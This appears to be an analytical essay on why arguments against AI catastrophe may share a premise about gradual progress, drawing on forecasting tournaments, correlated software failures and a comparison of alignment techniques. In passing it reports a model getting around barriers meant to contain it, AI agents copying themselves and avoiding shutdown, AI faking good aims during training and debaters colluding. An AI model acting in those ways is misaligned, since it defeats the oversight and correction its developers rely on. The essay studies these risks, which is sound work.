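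This work should not count as a reason to expect safety, because Byrnes himself still thinks doom is very likely. He recommends being determined to make things go well, but he doesn't recommend expecting that they will.

### How far above people AI can rise

The table compares the six arguments. "Holds" means only that the change does not weaken the argument, which may have been weak to begin with.

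| Argument | If takeoff is fast | If AI is of a new kind | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI need not seek power | Weaker | Partly holds | Takeover stays difficult, or buyers prefer less ambitious AI |
| Intelligence has limits | Weaker | Holds | AI cannot soon outnumber or replace people |
| Trade makes peace pay | Mostly fails | Holds | People have something to sell, and war stays costly |
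| Sparing people is cheap | Holds | Weaker | AI has at least a slight concern of the right kind |
| Learners share concepts | Holds if the method is ready | Holds | Values are a shared concept, and AI can be made to act on it |
| AI can have social drives | Holds if the recipe is ready | Holds for brain-like AI | The recipe works, and everyone who builds such AI uses it |

The arguments about power-seeking, limits and trade mostly share a premise of their own, that AI will not become too much more capable than people. A fast takeoff weakens these arguments mainly because AI would pass that point sooner, and a slow takeoff that reached the same level of capability would eventually weaken them just as much. The criticism of counting arguments is an exception, because it is about what training produces, however capable the AI becomes.

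The argument that a powerful AI would need few of its resources to spare people is strongest at the level of capability where the other three arguments fail. Someone who is unsure how powerful AI will become can therefore take some comfort from the four together, though only about human survival. The worst case may be an AI between these levels, which could win a war but only by killing most people.

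The arguments from shared concepts and social drives can hold even if AI goes well beyond human level, provided researchers finish difficult work in time. They are therefore better reasons to fund that work than to worry less about catastrophe.

Individually, these six arguments seem weaker than the four popular ones. The popular arguments can draw on experience, such as developers' record of repairing real systems and the history of how electricity spread. Nobody has traded with an AI that could win a war, or seen what a superintelligence does with people it no longer needs, so the evidence for these six is mostly analogies, simple models and personal guesses. But they do not all fail under the same conditions as the popular arguments, which makes them more useful to a worried person than their individual strength suggests.

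## What surveys and forecasting studies show about skeptics' reasons

People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe may do so for reasons other than the ones the best-known skeptics give. Forecasting studies offer some evidence of what these people believe, because researchers can ask them how likely they think a catastrophe is, why they think so, and what would change their estimate.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

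The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were specialists in AI or other dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world events a year or two ahead.

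The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a wider category of catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments, but neither group changed the other's estimates much.

Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions was too little. The Institute ran a second study partly to find out whether he was right.

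### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this second study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It took place in April and May 2023 and included 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also included 11 "concerned" participants, either AI safety researchers or general researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

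Over eight weeks the two groups argued on an online forum and in one-on-one video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31. By the end each side could state the other's best arguments well, so Alexander's explanation doesn't seem to fit these skeptics.

The two groups still disagreed about as much as before. The skeptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to developments outside the study, saying that politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

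The 0.12% figure is easy to misread because the study defined existential catastrophe very narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or world economic output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A world in which billions of people live permanently under AI's control would not count. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the skeptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%.

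Some skeptics were still concerned about the risk. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying.

### How the researchers scored a crux

The researchers wanted to find cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. They and the participants proposed about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the risk of existential catastrophe if it was. The researchers calculated their risk estimates for a no answer from those figures.

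They then scored each question in two ways. *Value of information* is how far one person should expect the answer to move their own estimate. If the estimate is *q* now and *p* after the answer, the size of the move is *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)), with logarithms to base 10. The score is the average size of the move for a yes and for a no, weighted by how likely each answer is.

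In one illustration, a forecaster named Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. The rise scores about 0.0080 and the fall about 0.0027, so the average weighted by their probabilities is 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.217. Alice's question therefore scores about 2% as much as certainty would, which is roughly as good as the concerned group's best questions.

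*Value of discrimination* measures how much learning the answer to a question should reduce disagreement between two people. The highest-scoring question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment.

Rosenberg and colleagues work this out for a skeptic and a concerned participant whom they call Blake and Yael:

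| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The two people start 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, and a no would narrow it to about 19. The researchers weight these outcomes using a 22% chance of a yes, which they get from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. On the study's logarithmic scale, the question should remove 5.35% of the disagreement. Averaging the two gaps with the same weights gives nearly the same result, a fall from 22.7 points to about 21.7.

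So answering the best question the study found would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place. It would also reduce the disagreement mainly by reassuring Yael. If several more years pass and nobody finds these abilities, she will worry less, whereas Blake's view will hardly change either way. Yael gives some weight to a form of the visible-failure premise, since she treats the absence of early signs as modest evidence of safety.

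### What would change the skeptics' minds

The estimates assuming a yes also come close to testing an argument by supposing one of its premises false. The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. Before the two groups supposed anything, their median estimates were about 25% and 0.1%.

| Supposed event by 2030 | Chance of it (concerned) | Chance of it (skeptics) | Risk if it happens (concerned) | Risk if it happens (skeptics) |
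|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes two major disasters, the second larger than the first | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Evaluators find the abilities described above | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1.0% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1.0% |
| The computing power needed for a top result falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.3% |
| AI writes and releases better AI-writing software without being asked | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
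| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |

The fourth and fifth events would be strong signs that the gradual-gain premise is false. Both groups tended to treat a hundredfold gain in a month as evidence that AI could improve itself, yet such a gain would only triple the median skeptic's estimate, to 0.3%. Evidence that AI had dangerous abilities or had already killed people would raise that estimate at least tenfold.

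If the skeptics' estimates were low only because they expected slow progress, assuming faster progress should have raised them more than this. This suggests they had other reasons too, at least for doubting extinction. But the evidence is weak, because participants spent no more than ten minutes on most of these questions, and a single leap in efficiency is a much smaller change than a two-month takeoff.

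Such answers can be unstable, as the first row shows. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk rose to 37% when they had about ten minutes to consider the two disasters, but fell to 17%, below where it had started, when they had about an hour for a nearly identical question. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. A disaster that people survive is a sign that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting, and these participants disagreed about which effect would be larger. They were split in the same way over METR's evaluations. Three of the 11 concerned participants would be less worried if evaluators found dangerous abilities, in some cases because it would mean that the evaluations worked.

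Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. The median skeptic would not change their forecast at all if leading alignment researchers became much less worried, while the median concerned participant would drop to 6%. This question was the most likely to widen the gap between the groups. Participants probably expected people who reasoned as they did to change their minds only for a good reason, and did not mean that they would simply copy their peers. But if skeptics rely on one another's views, eleven skeptics provide fewer than eleven independent judgements, like the two witnesses who read the same newspaper.

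### A difference of four centuries

The two groups agreed that powerful AI would probably exist by 2100, which outsiders might expect them to dispute. The researchers defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance of existing by then, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

They disagreed about what would follow. The researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

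To find out why, the researchers reread the skeptics' written reasons and called three of the skeptics. The skeptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. They thought AI's physical skills would lag behind its mental ones, and that AI might run short of useful data. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%.

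These reasons are close to the case for slow diffusion, and several also support the gradual-gain premise. But some skeptics may have answered "never" because they expect AI to become vastly capable and remain an obedient tool, which doesn't require anything to happen slowly.

Answers to a question about a wider set of bad outcomes suggest more clearly that timing matters. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average wellbeing below 4 on a scale of 10, whether caused by AI's own actions or by people misusing it.

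| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The columns do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.)

So the skeptics were not much more hopeful than the concerned group about where AI would eventually lead, but they mostly expected the trouble to come later. People who were confident that AI would be aligned by default would have little reason to give a 30% chance of such outcomes, unless they were thinking mainly of misuse. The belief that AI will gain power slowly therefore seems to explain this group's skepticism better than the belief that it will have good aims. It matters less for the 0.12% figure, since the skeptics had a separate reason for that estimate, which was that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone.

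### The reasons they gave

Rosenberg and colleagues sort most of the written disagreement under four headings: whether AI will develop far enough by 2100, how often AI will have goals that favour killing everyone, how hard it will remain to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They do not count how many people gave each reason. The closest they come is a survey at the end of the project, in which three skeptics said their main disagreement with the other side was that extinction would require a long chain of things to go wrong, and that long chains are improbable.

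This reasoning can produce very small probabilities. Six steps with a one-in-three chance each give about 0.14%, close to the skeptics' median. The calculation is sound only if each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and a single surprise, such as a very fast takeoff, could make several steps much more likely at once. Concerned participants made the reverse argument, that many things would have to go right for people to survive.

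The participants' comments include all four popular replies. One concerned participant, asked for the skeptics' best arguments, wrote that people would have time to make progress by trial and error before any AI could defeat them. Several skeptics said that new technology takes longer to catch on than its enthusiasts expect. Another skeptic expected superintelligence to have human values because it would learn from human data and develop from earlier AIs that had also learned from it.

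Stella, a concerned participant, tied the argument from mutual checks to a premise about smooth AI progress. She wrote that a superintelligent AI might be unable to break into military computers if many AIs nearly as capable wanted to stop it, and concluded that catastrophe might be avoided by default "if AI progress is smooth and continuous by default". This is one person's statement of the other side's case, but it shows that at least some people in the debate see that the argument depends on this premise.

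James, a skeptic, openly assumed that people would act after visible failures. He compared humanity to an immune system and said that an AI doing something bad would not be enough to raise his estimate of the risk, because people would respond. He also described what he called a warning paradox, in which his estimate was low partly because safety researchers' estimates were high, since worried people work harder on the problem. If he is right, his optimism is not a reason for those researchers to relax.

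More general habits of thought underlay these arguments. The skeptics were somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, such as large mammals on most continents. Expecting slow change in general could lead someone to accept the gradual-gain premise, unexamined, in every argument that uses it.

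The study can't show how common this is, because it had 22 participants, whom the organisers chose for disagreeing strongly and arguing well. Most of the skeptics were professional-quality forecasters rather than AI researchers or company executives, whose reasons may be quite different. People also don't always know why they believe something, and the argument they offer in a debate may not be the one that convinced them.

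Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, covers more people in less depth. The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would have the same reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown, and the least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Unfamiliarity might explain some experts' lack of worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Nor can unfamiliarity be the whole explanation, because the Institute's skeptics hardly changed their views after spending 80 hours on the subject.

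*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on different questions, namely which risks deserve priority and who should be responsible for them. No published study seems to have tested directly whether optimists' arguments share premises. Participants in such a study might rate each of their reasons, then rate them again supposing that takeoff will last two months.

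### How the forecasts have turned out

If skeptics expect slow change, they should also predict slow AI progress in the short term, and many of their short-term forecasts can now be checked. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Institute's summary of 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, reports that both groups again underestimated AI's progress on several standard tests of language models, superforecasters by more. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate change and nuclear war, the two groups were about equally accurate. So the superforecasters' methods were not poor in general, but they did worse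 on AI, where change was fastest.

This record is evidence against using "the world usually changes slowly" to predict AI's abilities, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. A forecaster can underestimate how fast AI's test scores will rise and still be right that AI will have acceptable aims, or that killing everyone is hard.

The Forecasting Research Institute is surveying AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. Its *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about how fast they will come. Summaries of such surveys need some care. The Institute corrected its presentation of one early question after readers found an error. In 2026, Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Institute had made superforecasters sound more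 bullish about AI than they were, though Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it promotes superforecasters' work.

### Where the 2030 questions stand

At least one of the questions from 2023 looks settled. It asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, and Claude supplied much of the 2026 proof. The skeptics came closer, having given this a 20% chance while the concerned group gave it 10%. But neither group had thought the answer would tell them much about the risk, and the median skeptic expected to learn nothing from it.

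Another question was whether AI would forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that AI systems were better than the general public but still worse than the best human forecasters. On ForecastBench, the Institute's ranking of forecasting skill, the median member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd by October 2025.

The question about METR is harder to judge because it requires an evaluator to conclude that AI has all three abilities, and dramatic incidents alone don't establish that. The conduct of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack resembles parts of what the question describes, but it doesn't amount to a finding that they could copy themselves and survive a determined attempt to shut them down.

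The skeptics gave a 5% chance, and the concerned group 30%, that a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of its own after the system had sought power, for example by hacking or by getting around its developer's restrictions. Events in 2026 came closer to this outcome when OpenAI withdrew its long-running model after the model got around the barriers meant to contain it. A strict judge might not count this, because the company restored limited access after adding safeguards.

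Even a clear yes would have raised the median skeptic's estimate only to 0.2%, if the skeptics predicted their own reactions correctly. But their predictions may have been wrong. Concerned participants mostly said that particular new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several lowered them during the study because governments had started to pay attention. A skeptic who said in 2023 that a rogue AI would barely change their estimate might also react quite differently to a real one.

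## How much four arguments are worth when they share a premise

How much the four popular replies should lower an estimate of the risk of catastrophe depends on whether they would tend to be wrong together. If each is probably right, and a catastrophe requires all four to be wrong, the risk seems tiny when people multiply the probabilities that each is wrong, much as some skeptics multiplied probabilities for long chains of unlikely steps.

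### An invented example

Suppose four arguments each have a 70% chance of being right, and there will be a catastrophe if and only if all four are wrong. These numbers are invented, so the results are not estimates of the real risk.

If the four arguments are independent and each has a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.3^4, or about 0.8%.

Now suppose that all four need the same premise, which has a 75% chance of being true. If it is true, each argument has a 90% chance of being right. If it is false, each has only a 10% chance, and apart from the premise the arguments have nothing in common. Each argument still has a 70% chance overall, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Someone who examined the arguments one at a time would notice no difference. But the chance that all four are wrong is now

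0.75 × 0.1^4 + 0.25 × 0.9^4 ≈ 16.4%.

This is about 20 times as high as before, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the premise is false. The chance that all four arguments are wrong is about 66% if the premise is false, but only 1 in 10,000 if it is true.

We can get the same result by checking the arguments in turn. The first has a 30% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the probability of the premise falls from 75% to 25%, so the second argument's chance of being wrong rises to 70%. If the second is wrong too, the third has an 87% chance of being wrong, and if the third is also wrong, the fourth has a 90% chance. Multiplying these four figures gives 16.4%. Using 30% every time would ignore the fact that each failure makes the remaining arguments more likely to be wrong.

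The four arguments together are worth about as much as one and a half independent arguments of the same strength. One argument alone would leave a 30% risk, and the four together leave less.

### Adding a fifth argument

A fifth argument that shares the premise and is as strong as the others lowers the risk only from 16.4% to 14.8%. An independent fifth argument with the same 70% chance of being right lowers it to 4.9%. It would take twelve more arguments that share the premise to lower the risk more than this one independent argument does.

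A weak argument can still be useful if it is independent. An independent argument with an 11% chance of being right would lower the risk to 14.6%, a slightly larger reduction than from an argument that shares the premise and has a 70% chance of being right. This is because almost all the remaining risk is in cases where the premise is false, and in those cases the argument that shares it has only a 10% chance of being right.

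So the number of arguments for optimism is a poor guide to how safe we are. If someone already relies on gradual progress, another reason why developers will have time to correct their mistakes adds little, and a mediocre reason that would still apply in a two-month takeoff may add more.

### How well supported the premise is

The harm from sharing a premise also depends on how likely the premise is to be true. The table varies only that probability. Its last column shows what the risk would be if the four arguments were independent but each just as strong.

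| Chance the premise is true | Chance each argument is right | All four wrong, shared premise | All four wrong, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 32.8% | 6.3% |
| 75% | 70% | 16.4% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 86% | 3.3% | 0.04% |

Making the arguments independent would reduce the risk by only about three percentage points if the shared premise is 95% likely to be true, but by more than 26 points if it is 50% likely. A shared premise is therefore not in itself an objection to a set of arguments. For example, every argument about bridges assumes that gravity will still work tomorrow, which is too certain for the shared assumption to matter.

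But 3.3% is still a large risk if the catastrophe is human extinction, and almost all of that risk comes from the 5% chance that the premise is false. When several arguments depend on one premise, evidence about the premise is usually more useful than another argument.

Engineers face the same problem when they have to show that critical software is safe. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used two arguments for the reliability of its protection software. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) tried to work out how much a second argument adds. In one of their illustrations, each argument has a 10% chance of relying on a false assumption. Even if the assumption is true, there is a 10% chance that the software is less reliable than the argument concludes, so one argument gives 81% confidence.

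A second argument raises confidence to 89.1% if there is a 1% chance that both assumptions are false, and to 85.5% if there is a 5% chance. If the two assumptions are always false together, the second argument adds nothing. The gains are small partly because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously assume that two sound arguments are no better than one, which limits confidence to 90%.

There is also reason to expect some dependence between the arguments even when nobody can name a shared premise. If we discover that one of our assumptions is false, we have probably misunderstood the subject in general, so we should trust our other assumptions less. For example, if a fast takeoff surprised most experts, it would be reasonable to doubt what they had expected about the goals of AI systems, even though takeoff speed doesn't determine those goals.

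Confidence in a premise can also be too high. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research showing that for more than a century, physicists were overconfident about how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light. Premises about an AI takeoff are harder to check, because nobody can repeat a takeoff the way physicists repeat one another's measurements. Assigning 95% probability to any premise about future AI would therefore need unusually good support.

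### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Programs written separately can also share faults. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities each independently wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of people. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed a short screening test, and the researchers ran each on the same million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from ambiguous or especially hard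 parts of the specification. All the agents worked from that specification, so it acted much like a shared premise.

Combining programs still helped a great deal. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. So dependence between arguments or systems is a reason to lower our confidence in the combination, but not to treat it as worthless.

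The result also matters for the argument from mutual checks, because agents built on different companies' models made some of the same mistakes even though they had no contact with one another and no reason to collude.

### Safety techniques that fail under the same conditions

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the closest published parallel to this analysis, the philosopher Leonard Dung and the machine learning researcher Florian Mai examine whether techniques for making AI safe would fail under the same conditions.

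They start from defence in depth, the practice of using several protections so that people stay safe if some of them fail. Nuclear power stations rely on it, and OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. Dung told Foom, a science journalism magazine, that there had been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth requires for AI.

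Dung and Mai compared seven techniques under seven conditions that might defeat them. They did this by reasoning about how each technique works, without running any experiments. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train language models:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback has another AI do the rating, following written principles.
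- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on the judgements of a less capable supervisor.

All three could fail under the same five conditions, including an AI that learns early in training to fake good aims, and tasks that are about as hard to judge as to do. A developer that used all three would therefore have much less protection than if they failed independently.

Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them. Dung and Mai judge that debate might expose an AI that fakes good aims but would fail if the debaters colluded, while representation engineering has the opposite strengths. The only condition that clearly defeats both is that a model draws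 dangerous lessons from its safety training when it meets new situations, and this condition threatens six of the seven techniques. The combination is promising only in theory, because nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

One of the seven conditions, "extreme or discontinuous AI capability development", resembles a failure of the gradual-gain premise and clearly defeats four techniques. However, it covers both sudden jumps and extreme capability. A sudden jump might defeat AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization by leaving the older AI too weak to judge the new one. Human feedback and debate would fail once AI became too capable for people to judge its work, even if that took fifty years. Only two of the four failures therefore support the idea that safety techniques depend on gradual progress.

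Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it covers only a sample of conditions and techniques. They don't estimate how likely each condition is, so their results can't be turned into a probability that all the techniques fail. But their advice to researchers fits the invented example. They recommend often prioritizing techniques with unusual weaknesses, even over techniques that fail less often but share weaknesses with the rest.

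*The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), a blog post from an optimist, accepts that the assumption of independence is the weak point of such calculations, since a powerful AI might break every protection at once. It answers that the AI would not know exactly which protections were in place. This is a fair point about techniques, which an AI has to find a way past, but it doesn't help the four popular replies, because they can all be wrong without any AI trying to defeat them.

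### Other ways to survive

The invented example assumes that catastrophe follows if all four arguments are wrong, but people might survive for a reason that none of the four mentions. A 50% chance of that would reduce the risk from 16.4% to 8.2%.

Philosophers have argued about this assumption in a similar model. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity might survive: extremely powerful AI proves too hard to build, people ban it, its goals keep it from destroying us, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of these fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of succeeding at that point, the risk is 6.25%. By destruction they mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of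 people's ability to direct their own lives.

This method fully accounts for dependence if people supply the right figures, but that is difficult. To estimate the chance that the fourth protection fails, people have to imagine a world in which the other three have already failed, and they may instead give the figure for an ordinary world. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that the relationships between the four layers make destruction more likely than it first appears.

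Dung objected that the list of survival stories may be incomplete, in which case the method overestimates the risk. His main example was a world where many powerful AIs keep one another in check. Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add this as a fifth story and accepted that their method gives an upper limit on the risk, but they doubted that the limit was far too high. They compared the problem to estimating how likely a friend is to skip a party. The usual reasons are illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if the real reason were something else. The comparison seems too generous, because people know from experience why friends skip parties but have no experience with superintelligence.

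The same arithmetic applies to arguments for expecting catastrophe. Grace and Young's ten arguments, for example, raise the estimated risk by less if they share a premise.

### Partial protection and partial dependence

The example also assumes that one correct argument removes the whole risk, but it might only reduce it. Slow diffusion, for instance, could give people more time without guaranteeing that they use it well. If each correct argument halves the remaining risk, four independent arguments leave a risk of 17.9%, and four that share the 75% premise leave 27.2%. The relative gap between these figures is smaller than before, but both risks are much higher. When arguments offer only partial protection, even independent ones can't produce the tiny risk we got by multiplying their four chances of failure.

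Real arguments may also depend on different premises that tend to fail together. Suppose that two of the four arguments need one premise and the other two need another, and that each premise has a 75% chance of being true. If the premises are independent, the chance that all four arguments are wrong is 4.4%. If the premises are always true or false together, that chance returns to 16.4%. If there is a 15% chance that both premises are false, it is about 10%. The gradual-gain and representativeness premises could fail together in this way, because the discovery that Byrnes fears would make both false.

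An argument may depend only partly on a premise. Suppose that each of the four has an 80% chance of being right if the shared premise is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Each still has a 70% chance of being right overall, but the chance that all four are wrong is only 3.4%, compared with 16.4% when they depended heavily on the premise. If only one of the four depends partly on the premise and the rest depend heavily on it, the chance that all four are wrong is about 11%. An optimist can therefore strengthen the combined case a lot by showing that an argument keeps much of its force without gradual progress, even if the argument is no more convincing overall.
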